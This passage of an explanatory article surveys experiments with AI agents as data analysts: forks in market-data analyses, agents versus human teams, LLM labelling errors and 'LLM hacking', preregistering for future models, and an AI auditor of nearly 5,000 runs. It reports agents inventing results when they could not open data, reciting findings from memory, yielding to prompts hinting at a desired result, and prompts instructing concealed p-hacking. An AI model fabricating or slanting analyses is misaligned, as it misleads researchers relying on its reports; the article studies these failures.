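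For their version, Gao and Xiao ran 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the more expensive Opus 4.6. The data covered SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, from 2015 to 2024. Its roughly seven billion rows recorded every trade and every change in the best buying and selling prices. Each agent worked in a sealed container because agents in trial runs without containers had found and copied each other's results. Each agent delivered its code, a file of estimates and a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words. A run typically took less than an hour and cost about $3.

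The agents expressed their trends in different units, so another agent converted each one to a percentage of the measure's average level per year.

| Question: did this change? | Median trend (% a year) | Interquartile range | Most influential fork | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or original units | 88% |
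| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or original units | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure of impact | 62% |

The agents agreed most where the instructions defined the measure. The instructions defined the quoted spread as the difference between the best selling price and the best buying price, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. Their estimates differed slightly, mostly because some agents fitted the trend to the spread itself and others to its logarithm. The instructions gave no such definition for price impact, which is how far trading moves the price. The 84 agents that measured it trade by trade found a median fall of 13 per cent a year. Another 60 used the Amihud ratio, which divides price movements by the dollars traded,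 and found a median fall of under 3 per cent.

For four of the six questions, the interquartile range was more than three times the median agent's standard error. The agents' reported standard errors therefore left out most of the uncertainty about what another agent would have found.

### Dollars or shares

For the volume question, the agents' only instructions were "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents added up the dollar value of the trades and found that volume rose by about 6.1 per cent a year. The other 60 counted the shares traded and found that volume fell by about 4.6 per cent a year.

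Both answers are correct. The price of a share in SPY roughly doubled over the period, so the same number of shares was worth more at the end. Suppose investors trade 100 million shares a day at $200 each, and ten years later trade 65 million a day at $400. The number of shares traded has fallen by 35 per cent, but their value has risen by 30 per cent, from $20 billion to $26 billion.

Dollar volume and share volume are different estimands, since the first measures how much money changes hands and the second how many units of the fund do. A report that names its measure is accurate, but its reader would not learn that the other, equally ordinary measure moved in the opposite direction. The reader could not tell from statistical significance either, because all 150 estimates had p-values below 0.05. Estimates from agents that chose the same measure hardly differed, with an interquartile range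 of 0.25 for dollar volume and 0.11 for share volume.

### Calculating one fork's share of the variance

Gao and Xiao used R-squared to measure how much of the variation in estimates each fork explains. Suppose there are only four agents. Two count dollars and report trends of +5 and +7 per cent a year, and two count shares and report −4 and −6.

1. The average of all four estimates is 0.5. Their distances from it are 4.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 6.5, and the squares of these distances add up to 125.
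2. The average is 6 among the agents that count dollars and −5 among those that count shares. Each estimate is 1 away from the average of its own group, so the squared distances now add up to 4.
3. R-squared is 1 − 4/125, or about 0.97. Knowing whether an agent counted dollars or shares removes 97 per cent of the variation.

The same calculation on the 150 real estimates gives 95 per cent.

The calculation takes one fork at a time, so the shares of variance for different forks can overlap. For price impact, the choice of measure explains 62 per cent of the variance, the weighting of trades 48 per cent and the use of logarithms 36 per cent. These add up to 146 per cent because agents that made one of these choices also tended to make another.

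R-squared also depends on how many agents choose each option. If all 150 had counted dollars, the fork would have explained none of the variance, even though counting shares would still have reversed the answer. Comparing agents can therefore miss a fork that greatly affects the result.

Extreme estimates also affect the share of variance that a choice explains. For volatility, estimates from agents that made the same choice about logarithms had an interquartile range of at most 0.12, yet that choice explains only 21 per cent of the variance. A few outliers probably account for much of the remainder.

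### When the sign depends on a minus sign

In the market efficiency question, a small step in the code can reverse a trend. In an efficient market, past price changes should not help predict the next one. One way to check this is to measure autocorrelation, the correlation between one price change and the next, which should be zero. Autocorrelation can be positive or negative, so an agent has to choose whether to average the raw values or their absolute values.

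Suppose the autocorrelation is −0.06 on one day and +0.02 on another in the first year, and −0.06 and +0.04 on two days in the last year. The signed average moves from −0.02 to −0.01, closer to zero, which suggests that the market became more efficient. The absolute average rises from 0.04 to 0.05, which suggests that it became less efficient. The two averages give opposite results because positive and negative days cancel in the signed average but not in the absolute one.

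Among the agents that used autocorrelation, the median trend was +1.6 per cent a year with absolute values and −0.6 per cent with signed ones. The signed figure is hard to interpret because converting a trend to a percentage means dividing it by the measure's average. A signed autocorrelation can average close to zero, which inflates the percentage, or below zero, which reverses its sign. The choice between absolute and signed values explains only 17 per cent of the variance in the efficiency estimates, so it is a much less complete explanation than the choice between dollars and shares.

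### Each model has its habits

Sonnet and Opus agents tended to choose different measures. For market efficiency, 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals. Opus agents used logarithms for the quoted spread in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for Sonnet. For the realized spread, which is roughly what a dealer earns on a trade after the price has had time to move, 79 per cent of Sonnet agents weighted every trade equally, while most Opus agents gave larger trades more weight. Switching from one model to the other may therefore change the method even if the user didn't ask for that.

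Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the variation in results comes from differences between models rather than between runs of the same model. Their March figures support this for the quoted spread, where the choice of model explains 45 per cent of the variance. It explains 13 per cent or less for market efficiency, realized spread, volume and price impact. Sonnet agents split evenly between measuring volume in dollars and in shares, so running Sonnet twice could easily give opposite answers about volume.

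As a check, Gao and Xiao gave the same task to Codex, and 35 agents completed it. On the well-defined questions they matched the Claude agents closely, with a median trend of −6.2 per cent for the quoted spread and +2.9 per cent for volatility. All but one of the 35 measured volume in shares. The one that measured it in dollars found a rise of 5.8 per cent, close to the Claude agents' figure for dollar volume. The trend in autocorrelation was −0.7 per cent for absolute values and +6.7 per cent for signed ones, whereas the Claude agents found a positive trend for absolute values and a negative one for signed values. Only four Codex agents used signed values, so their figure is unreliable.

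### Peer review and imitation

In the human project, teams revised their work after feedback, and the interquartile range shrank by 47 per cent over four stages. O'Donovan (2026) reports, in discussion slides on the related paper *AI "Errors"*, that the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrank by 68 per cent. Gao and Xiao put their agents through two similar rounds of revision.

First, two AI reviewers, one running on Sonnet and one on Opus, scored each report and described its main weaknesses. In response, 42 per cent of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11 per cent on every question. The reviewers raised different objections to different reports, and the revisions had no common direction. Across the six questions, 28 per cent of estimates moved towards the median and 36 per cent moved away from it.

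Each agent then read the five reports with the highest review scores and revised its work again. The 80 to 99 per cent reduction in the spread of estimates that Gao and Xiao report applies only to some measures, and only among agents using the same measure. Across all agents, the interquartile range fell for the quoted spread (from 0.43 to 0.01), price impact (from 10.34 to 2.09) and the realized spread (from 5.28 to 3.01). It stayed the same for volume and rose for market efficiency and volatility.

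The agents' changes followed the contents of the five reports they had read. Four of the reports measured price impact trade by trade. Of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to measuring it that way, and all 84 agents already measuring it that way kept doing so. For volatility, the share of agents that made a separate adjustment for the years 2020 and 2022 rose from 1 to 96 per cent. This adjustment cut the estimated trend from about 3 per cent a year to about 0.2 per cent in original units or 1.2 per cent in logarithms. The spread grew because of this new gap between the estimates in original units and in logarithms.

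Two reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in trades. By the end, 78 of the 90 agents that had started with dollars had switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had started with shares had switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. The interquartile range did not change because the dollar and share groups were each still large enough to contain one of the quartiles.

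Of the agents that started with dollars, 87 per cent ended with shares, compared with 17 per cent of those that started with shares. The agents tended to abandon whatever they had used before, perhaps because they took the prompt's request for a revised version as a reason to change something. Gao and Xiao call the switching a near-random reshuffle, but in a random reshuffle an agent's old measure would not predict its new one. Either way, the switches had little to do with which measure suited the question better.

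### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a question has a right answer, T. Agent i reports T + b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the agents share and eᵢ is the agent's own error. The spread of the reports depends only on the eᵢ, because b moves every report by the same amount. Averaging the reports of more agents makes the individual errors cancel but does not reduce b. A narrow spread is therefore evidence that the individual errors are small, but not that the shared error is.

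Agents running on the same model share their training and many habits, so b may be large. Imitation makes this worse, since agents that copy a report also copy its mistakes. AI reviewers chose the five reports, and Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the reviewers may have favoured methods their own model tends to use. The 150 similar estimates of price impact after the final round therefore provided much less evidence than 150 independent estimates would have.

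A further problem is that the volume question has no single T until somebody decides whether to count dollars or shares. A user who ran only Codex would have seen 34 of 35 agents choose the same measure, and might have concluded that there was nothing to decide. Disagreement is more useful, and Gao and Xiao suggest running a batch of agents before a study starts, because a wide spread would show that the question needs a more precise definition. They later developed a method in which one agent lists the forks directly, instead of relying on many agents to find them by chance.

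Testing whether agents are right requires data with a known answer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) built such a dataset about hospital mergers and tested fourteen models on it. The models most likely to reach the correct conclusion under neutral wording were often the most likely to abandon it when the prompt hinted at a desired result. Gao and Xiao cite this study, along with 2026 papers by Cui and Alexander and by Rabanser and colleagues, as concurrent work that supports the pilot's findings with other data and models.

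### Language models beside the 164 human teams

Gao and Xiao used a different market and mostly different questions from the human project, so they could compare agents with people only loosely. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) used the original hypotheses and trades in *AI “Errors”*. In 158 runs, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the human teams. The data were confidential, so the model saw only a description and ten sample lines. It wrote a program, the researchers' system ran it on the real data, and the model repaired the code if it failed.

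The human and AI estimates had statistically different distributions for five of the six hypotheses. The AI runs produced fewer extreme values. Their range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was narrower on five hypotheses, though their interquartile range was narrower on only three. For the clients' share of trading volume, which the data identify directly, the medians were close, at −3.7 per cent a year for the AI runs and −3.3 per cent for the human teams. The interquartile range was 0.1 for the AI runs and 1.2 for the teams.

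The exception was the share of client trades that used market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. The interquartile range was 4.1 for the AI runs and 0.8 for the human teams, and a tenth of the AI runs reported rises of 120 per cent a year or more. One possible cause is that the field identifying these orders exists only from November 2009, so a program that counted no earlier trades as market orders would find a very large false increase. The wider spread among the AI runs also counts against a conjecture in Gao and Xiao's March version, that the spread among agents is a lower bound on the spread among human researchers.

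To find out which choices distinguished the model from the human teams, Huang and colleagues matched every analysis to the nearest path in a multiverse from the human project. This multiverse has seven forks and 1,440 paths for market efficiency. The human teams had described their choices in a survey, and a separate run of GPT-5.2 classified the choices in the AI programs.

| Choice | Market efficiency: human teams | Market efficiency: GPT-5.2 | Client share of volume: human teams | Client share of volume: GPT-5.2 |
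|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat outliers | 34% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Remove the start and end of the trading day | 24% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Exclude certain days | 16% | 1% | 16% | 1% |
| Analyze daily values | 32% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The human teams and the AI agents differed most in how they estimated a trend. Most human teams calculated the percentage change from each period to the next and averaged these changes. No GPT-5.2 run did so, and neither did any of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents. Other models sometimes use this method. When Huang and colleagues added runs of three older OpenAI models for market efficiency, 169 of the 620 runs used it, more than a third of the older models' runs.

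Averaging percentage changes is risky with daily data. A measure that alternates between 1 and 2 has no trend, but its changes alternate between +100 and −50 per cent and average +25 per cent a day. In the multiverse, daily data and relative changes are associated with extreme falls in market efficiency and extreme rises in the clients' share of volume. Huang and colleagues attribute the falls to a bias that builds up when an analyst compounds many daily changes over a year. They use the term "AI error" for any departure from the human distribution, whether or not it is a mistake. Menkveld (2026), in a short summary of *AI "Errors"*, describes the absence of extreme falls from the model's results as a benevolent error, because the model avoided a human bias.

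The multiverse exaggerates some differences. For market efficiency, the median actual estimate was −0.2 per cent for the AI runs and −1.1 per cent for the human teams. After matching to the nearest path, the medians became +3.5 and −4.8 per cent. The listed forks evidently do not capture everything the analysts did.

### Nobody told the agents to look for outliers

For market efficiency, 56 of the 164 human teams adjusted extreme values. Of these, 23 trimmed them, which means deleting them, and 33 winsorized them, which means replacing them with a less extreme cut-off value. For the clients' share of volume, 53 teams did one or the other. None of the 158 GPT-5.2 runs did either, nor did any of the 620 runs by the four OpenAI models. Huang and colleagues write in their conference slides that AIs "never treat outliers".

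That is too broad a statement about AI agents. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, 7 per cent of the Claude agents winsorized and 8 per cent trimmed or clipped extreme values. Those agents could open the data and look for strange values, while GPT-5.2 had to write its program after seeing at most ten lines of the data. The instructions for GPT-5.2 also called the data "clean", meaning only that every file had the same format. The human teams worked from the same project materials, so this wording cannot be the whole explanation.

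Leaving outliers in is not necessarily wrong, and it explains little of the gap between the model and the teams. Huang and colleagues scored each option by multiplying the difference in median estimate between paths with and without it by how much more often one group chose it. For market efficiency, paths that left outliers untreated had a median estimate 0.59 points higher, and the model left them untreated 34 percentage points more often than the teams did. The resulting score is 0.20, compared with 1.64 for averaging relative changes. These scores describe associations, because analysts who make one choice often make others with it.

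O'Donovan objects to treating human practice as the standard. If no one knows the true trend, a difference between people and a model could reflect a fault in either, or a vague question. He would reserve the word "error" for clear mistakes such as wrong units, and call defensible differences "divergences". Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the best human work, but only eight teams met their criteria. O'Donovan also points out that repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering on different days than like 164 research teams, so their spread should be narrower.

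O'Donovan also asks whether the model or the prompt is responsible for the missing steps. The human teams had to write a paper and justify their choices, while GPT-5.2 had to return only a working program and a list of packages. He proposes comparing unguided runs with runs whose prompt requires the model to discuss outliers, the start and end of the trading day, and how often to sample the data. If the model then treated outliers about as often as the human teams did, a checklist in the prompt would be enough to fix the omission.

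## Turning text into variables with a language model

The trades in the market experiments were already numbers, but much other data is text, such as survey answers, news reports and medical notes, and has to be turned into numbers before a regression can use it. Researchers used to pay trained people to do this. An analysis agent can now label thousands of documents in minutes, either by reading them itself or by writing code that sends them to another model. Labelling adds new choices to the analysis, and labelling errors can produce false findings.

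### How an answer becomes a number

Suppose workers in the wage survey also described their jobs in their own words, and the user wants to know whether the training course affected job satisfaction. The agent writes a prompt with a definition of "dissatisfied" and an instruction to answer yes or no. For each worker, the agent's code puts the answer into the prompt, sends it to a model, searches the reply for "yes" or "no" and stores a 1 or a 0. After 2,000 calls, the data file has a new column, which the agent uses as the outcome in a regression on course attendance. The values in that column are a model's readings of what the workers wrote, but the regression treats them as facts about the workers.

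At least six forks lie behind that column:

- which model does the labelling
- how the prompt words the question
- how the prompt defines each label
- the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words
- the output format, such as one word or a short explanation, and one text per prompt or ten
- the rule for unusable answers, such as a refusal or "partly", which the code can drop, send again or count as a no

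Three models, five wordings and two options at each of the other four forks make 240 ways to build one column. Pairing each of these with each of the 36 paths through the wage survey gives 8,640 combinations.

A definition can be incomplete even when experts wrote it. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined two published codebooks, the documents that tell coders how to apply each label. Coders use one of them to sort statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or only describes what happened. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Some of the rules had probably existed only in the training sessions, and a model given the codebook would have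 to guess them.

When Tai and Li rewrote the unclear rules, the models made the targeted errors less often on new documents. Some rewrites helped with one model but not another, so the best definition may depend on the model. A model may also apply its default meaning of a concept instead of the definition in the prompt. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) investigates this problem.

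Many of these settings are defaults that nobody chose. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) first used GPT-4 for labelling at a temperature of 0.7 because that was the default, and later settled on 0.5 and 0.7 by trial and error. The paper reports this, but an agent that omits the temperature from its code uses the default and leaves no sign of a decision. It is unclear how much temperature matters. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes it as the most influential setting for label quality, whereas in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) raising it changed the error of three GPT models only modestly.

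Output format can change the labels a model assigns. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was always a person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes when it received the reviews one at a time, but it attributed 13 to AI when it received them in batches of ten.

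### A difference made of errors

Labelling errors do the most damage when they are more common in one group than in another. Suppose 1,000 of the workers took the course, 1,000 did not, and 200 in each group are dissatisfied, so the course made no difference. But the course taught people to write in more detail, so those who took it mention more small annoyances in their answers, which the model sometimes wrongly labels as dissatisfaction.

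| | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied workers | 200 | 200 |
| Dissatisfied, and labelled dissatisfied | 180 | 180 |
| Satisfied, but labelled dissatisfied | 16 | 64 |
| All workers labelled dissatisfied | 196 (19.6%) | 244 (24.4%) |

The labels show a difference of 4.8 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.01. An agent would report that the course made people less satisfied with their jobs. Write e for a worker's label minus the truth, so that e is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct label. Then

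difference in labels = true difference + (average e with the course − average e without it)

Here that is 0 + (0.044 − (−0.004)) = 0.048. If the model had made the same errors in both groups, the two averages would have cancelled.

An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the problem, because 94 per cent of the labels are correct. Data on ten times as many workers would not help either, because the false difference would stay at 4.8 points and its p-value would become far smaller.

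Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar case, in which a model reads 10,000 patients' notes to find out whether a new drug causes a reaction. The true effect was 1.0. A labeller that made random errors and was right 85 per cent of the time gave an estimate of 0.62, because random errors blur the difference between groups. A second labeller was right 94 per cent of the time but missed more reactions among patients on the new drug, and gave 0.37. A third was equally accurate but missed more reactions in the comparison group, and gave 1.43. Both of the more accurate labellers gave estimates further from the true effect than the first labeller did, although the third's was only slightly further.

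It is less clear how often real models make such uneven errors. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of human evaluators from different demographic groups. In two datasets, the model disagreed with every group about equally often. In a third, it disagreed with 38 per cent of the labels from Black evaluators and with 23 to 30 per cent of those from other ethnic groups. None of the study's 21 tests for such gaps remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

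Changing the labeller can change the results of a published study. Yang and Wang had eight models replace the human graders in scoring essays from a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. Every model's scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model that agreed best with the graders did not give the estimate closest to theirs. In a second study, about whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news, labels from some models reproduced the original finding, while labels from others gave results in the opposite direction.

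### LLM hacking

In September 2025, researchers introduced the term "LLM hacking" for cases where a labelling model's settings lead to a wrong statistical conclusion, whether by accident or through deliberate manipulation. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, use the narrower term "prompt-hacking" for adjusting prompts until the output supports a desired result.

The LLM-hacking study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a tweet is relevant to a topic or whether a sentence in a party manifesto is left-wing. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task and a temperature of 0. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

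Let φ stand for one configuration, meaning a model and a prompt. For a hypothesis h, let G(h) be the conclusion from human labels: + or − for a significant difference in either direction, and 0 for no significant difference. Let L(h, φ) be the conclusion from the model's labels. LLM hacking occurs whenever L(h, φ) ≠ G(h), which can happen in three ways:

- a false positive, where G is 0 and L is + or −
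- a missed effect, where G is + or − and L is 0
- a wrong sign, where one is + and the other is −

Hacking risk is the average chance of a wrong conclusion over all configurations:

risk = ½ × (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + wrong-sign rate)

The false-positive rate is calculated over the hypotheses for which G is 0, and the other two rates are calculated over the rest. Halving the sum gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight. Hacking feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration φ gives a particular wrong conclusion. If, for each hypothesis without a real difference, one configuration in ten gave a false positive, the false-positive rate would be 10 per cent, but false positives would be feasible for 100 per cent of those hypotheses.

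| | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion parameters | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 25.8% | 25.7% | 26.3% | 8.0% |
| Missed effects | 59.1% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 93.0% |
| Wrong signs | 15.7% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Hacking risk | 50.3% | 31.6% | 31.2% | 52.6% |

Larger models missed fewer effects and got fewer signs wrong, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest one. Random labels produced far fewer false positives, because their errors do not depend on the group. This suggests that the models' errors often differed between groups, as in the example of the training course. Accuracy only partly predicted whether the conclusions would be correct. On one task, labels that scored 93 per cent on a common accuracy measure still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

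Some of these wrong conclusions are minor. If the human labels gave p = 0.06 and the model's labels gave p = 0.04, the researchers counted a false positive. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, and when the conclusions differed, the two estimates differed significantly in only 58 to 66 per cent of cases. The researchers also treated the human labels as the truth, after removing texts on which the human coders disagreed. About half of the hypotheses came from random splits, text length or the presence of a keyword, so nobody had a reason to test them outside the study.

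Feasibility was much higher than risk. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses without a difference, at least one configuration gave a false positive. Where a difference existed, at least one configuration hid it in 98 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed it in about 68 per cent. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 configurations, and 90 independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive 99 per cent of the time. With only the seven best models, the figures fell to 70 per cent for false positives, 68 per cent for hidden effects and 20 per cent for reversals.

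The researchers chose the configurations and gave each one equal weight. Their results therefore show what an agent could obtain by changing the settings, but not which settings agents choose or whether they would search for a particular result. The models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

### Corrections that use human labels

A sample of human labels can reveal uneven errors. Suppose a person labels 100 randomly chosen workers from each group in the training example. The agent can compare these labels with the model's to estimate the average e in each group, then subtract it from the results for all 2,000 workers. On average this removes the false difference of 4.8 points. But 100 workers per group give only a rough estimate of the model's errors, so the standard error of the difference rises from about 1.9 points to about 3.7. The corrected analysis would usually miss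 a real difference of five points.

The LLM-hacking study found the same trade-off when it compared 21 ways of using human labels. Adding human labels to the model's labels without a correction left the false-positive rate at 30 to 38 per cent. One correction method, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. But such corrections could raise the rate of missed effects and wrong signs by up to 60 percentage points.

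On average, discarding the model's labels and using only 1,000 human labels gave a hacking risk of about 20 per cent, lower than with any method that used a model. Using human labels to pick the best model for each task reduced the risk by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Choosing which texts people labelled, instead of drawing them at random, made little difference.

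### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Human labels cost money, and corrections do not stop a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting one. Ordinary preregistration prevents this kind of search when the data do not yet exist, but a language model is available as soon as its developer releases it. A researcher can try 50 prompts in an afternoon, preregister the one that gave the result they wanted, and then run the study as if for the first time. Rerunning the reported prompt would produce much the same labels, so the finding would look reproducible.

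Thomas and colleagues propose to make the model the part that does not exist yet. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher develops the prompt, settings and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher preregisters all of these, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the analysis on that model and reports the result.

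The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. For example, it can set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan also has to specify what counts as an unusable answer and how many unusable answers would disqualify a model, in which case the study would switch to the next eligible one.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. One used the 2020 peer reviews, none of which were written by AI. The other used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, and a model had to say which day in each pair had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. They counted a configuration as a hack if it attributed at least 3 per cent of the reviews to AI or picked the second day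 in at least 53 per cent of pairs.

When tried on the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the review task and 32 of 44 failed on the diary task. The researchers also preregistered a test on March 25, 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Of the seven configurations that had been hacks on the previous model, GPT 5.4, only one was a hack on Grok 4.20. When the researchers imitated a cheat who preregisters the most promising configuration, at least 60 per cent of hacks still failed.

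These failure rates are easier to interpret alongside the rate for unselected configurations. On the diary task, 24 per cent of all usable combinations of model and configuration were hacks. Among configurations that were hacks on one model, 27 per cent were also hacks on the next, so a cheat would gain almost nothing by selecting them. On the review task, the figures were 12 and 26 per cent, which suggests that some weaknesses carry over from one model to another.

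The diary hacks were also weak. With 100 pairs, a result is significant at the 0.05 level only if the model picks the second day at least 59 per cent of the time, and just two combinations reached that figure. The experiment shows that small shifts often disappear with a new model, but it provides little evidence about hacks strong enough to produce a publishable p-value.

The wait is short if several developers' models are eligible. A researcher who preregistered on a random day in the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average, with a median of 10.3. Limiting the plan to one developer would usually lengthen the wait.

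A new model might also fail to detect a real effect. To test this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55 to 95 per cent of pairs. They then compared how often the new model confirmed an effect with how often the original model did on a fresh sample. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, so they found no detectable loss of power. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a modest loss, and this test again used the 53 per cent threshold and only the diary task.

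The procedure stops a researcher from fitting a prompt to one model's mistakes, but it does not help with mistakes that most models share. If the next model also misclassified detailed answers as dissatisfied, the false effect of the training course would reappear in a fully preregistered analysis. The procedure also does not prevent a researcher from searching the texts themselves for chance differences. A researcher who finds one in a subgroup of workers can preregister that subgroup, and an accurate new model will reproduce the difference because the workers' answers have not changed.

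## Nearly 5,000 analyses checked by an AI auditor

Preregistration restricts an analyst's choices before the work starts. Alternatively, agents can analyze the data freely, and another model can read the trace of each run afterwards. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tried this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, with 4,946 runs on three datasets. They gave some agents instructions that favoured one answer, which tested whether the audit would remove biased analyses. About two thirds of the runs passed the audit, and among those, the instructions still had a large effect on the conclusion.

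### Three questions with fixed estimands

Each agent received a data file, a hypothesis and the estimand it had to report.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards in football | Referees are more likely to send off players with dark skin than players with light skin | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| Trial of AI help with coding | AI help makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of the geometric mean time with AI to the time without it |
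| US election surveys, 1948–2020 | People who watch more national TV news show a tighter link between their professed ideology and their policy positions | Standardized regression coefficient of TV news on the mismatch between the two |

Twenty-nine human teams had already analyzed the red-card file, and its main result is now so well known that a model may have memorized it during training. The coding trial dates from 2025, so it was probably not in the models' training data, and Bertran and colleagues also reversed the direction of its hypothesis. They designed the survey question so that prior knowledge would help little.

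In the market experiment, agents gave opposite answers about trading volume because some counted dollars and others counted shares. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand to prevent this kind of disagreement. For example, if referees send off 5 in 1,000 players with dark skin and 4 in 1,000 with light skin, the odds ratio is 1.25, which sounds substantial, but the difference in probability is 0.1 percentage points, which sounds tiny. Two agents that each reported one of these figures would seem to disagree even though they had found the same thing.

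The agents still decided how to clean the data and handle missing values, which covariates to include and which model to fit. For the surveys, they also chose which election years to pool and whether to use survey weights, which correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample.

Such choices can matter a lot even when the estimand is fixed. A geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, converted back to the original units, and zero has no logarithm. Suppose four coding tasks have recorded times of 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. An agent that drops the zero gets a geometric mean of 60 minutes, while one that adds one minute to every time, a common fix, gets about 22. If only one arm of the trial contained zeros, this choice could change the ratio almost threefold. The agents in the experiment handled zeros in different ways.

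The instructions also did not fully specify the estimand, since agents could still change it through their choices of covariates and exclusions. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from agents answering different questions, as well as from their using different methods.

### Five sets of instructions

Bertran and colleagues used four models as analysts: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each run lasted at most 250 messages or 60 minutes. They set the temperature to 1.0 so that repeated runs would differ.

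Each agent had one of five personas. In the neutral version, the agent was told to act as an expert statistician and produce a rigorous, fully documented analysis. A sceptical version added that the agent suspected the hypothesis was false and should try to disprove it. In an enthusiastic version, the agent was told that it already believed the hypothesis and needed the analysis as the last piece of evidence for a paper, but still had to follow sound practice.

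The prompts for the other two personas told the agent to p-hack. The confirmation-seeking prompt described the task as a stress test of how far the data could support the hypothesis. It told the agent to search exhaustively through transformations, subgroups and models, and to report the defensible specification that most supported the hypothesis. The agent was also told to use one-sided tests and to present outlier removal as routine quality control. It had to describe this approach openly and could not invent data. The strong version added "Do not mention this anywhere in your report" and a paragraph in capital letters telling the agent to maximize the evidence by any means.

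### How the audit works

The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each run, the audit had five steps.

1. The auditor received the whole conversation, including every tool call, its output and the final report. Its prompt cast it as a critical reviewer for a leading journal and told it to check that the report matched the analysis.
2. It gave the run a score from 0 to 10 on each of several dimensions, with a description of what 0, 5 and 10 meant.
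3. It chose one of four verdicts: compliant, minor issues, major issues or noncompliant. If it could not find the results that the agent claimed to have produced, every score had to be zero.
4. It extracted the estimate, the confidence interval, the p-value and the agent's conclusion in a form that a program could read.
5. A filter kept the run if the verdict was compliant or minor issues and the report contained all the required results. The filter ignored the size and direction of the estimate.

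Bertran and colleagues count 13 dimensions, but their appendix defines 12. These cover whether the analysis targets the right estimand, respects the study design, builds variables as specified, quantifies uncertainty, checks assumptions, tests robustness, uses suitable methods, reports everything required, is clearly explained, draws a justified conclusion, includes enough detail to be reproduced, and allows comparison with other runs. None covers how many specifications the agent tried before choosing one. But the auditor's comments mentioned specification search far more often for runs that failed than for runs that passed.

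Separately, two of the researchers built a codebook for each dataset, a list of forks and options, to record the agents' choices. Each independently used language models to draft one, and they then merged their drafts. Models then read each run's code and report and assigned its choices to the codebook. The researchers used the results to draw specification curves. But a codebook can miss a fork that its authors did not expect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), a later mapping of these runs, reports that a third of the 1,120 choices extracted from 207 of the red-card runs fitted no category.

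### Which runs failed

Early pilot runs showed why the auditor needed the trace. Some agents could not open the data because of a fault in their software environment, but still wrote confident reports with invented results. Others reported the published red-card findings from memory. Either kind of report could look like a real analysis, but the trace would show that no code had produced the numbers.

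In the main experiment, 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed. The table gives the percentage of runs that the audit excluded.

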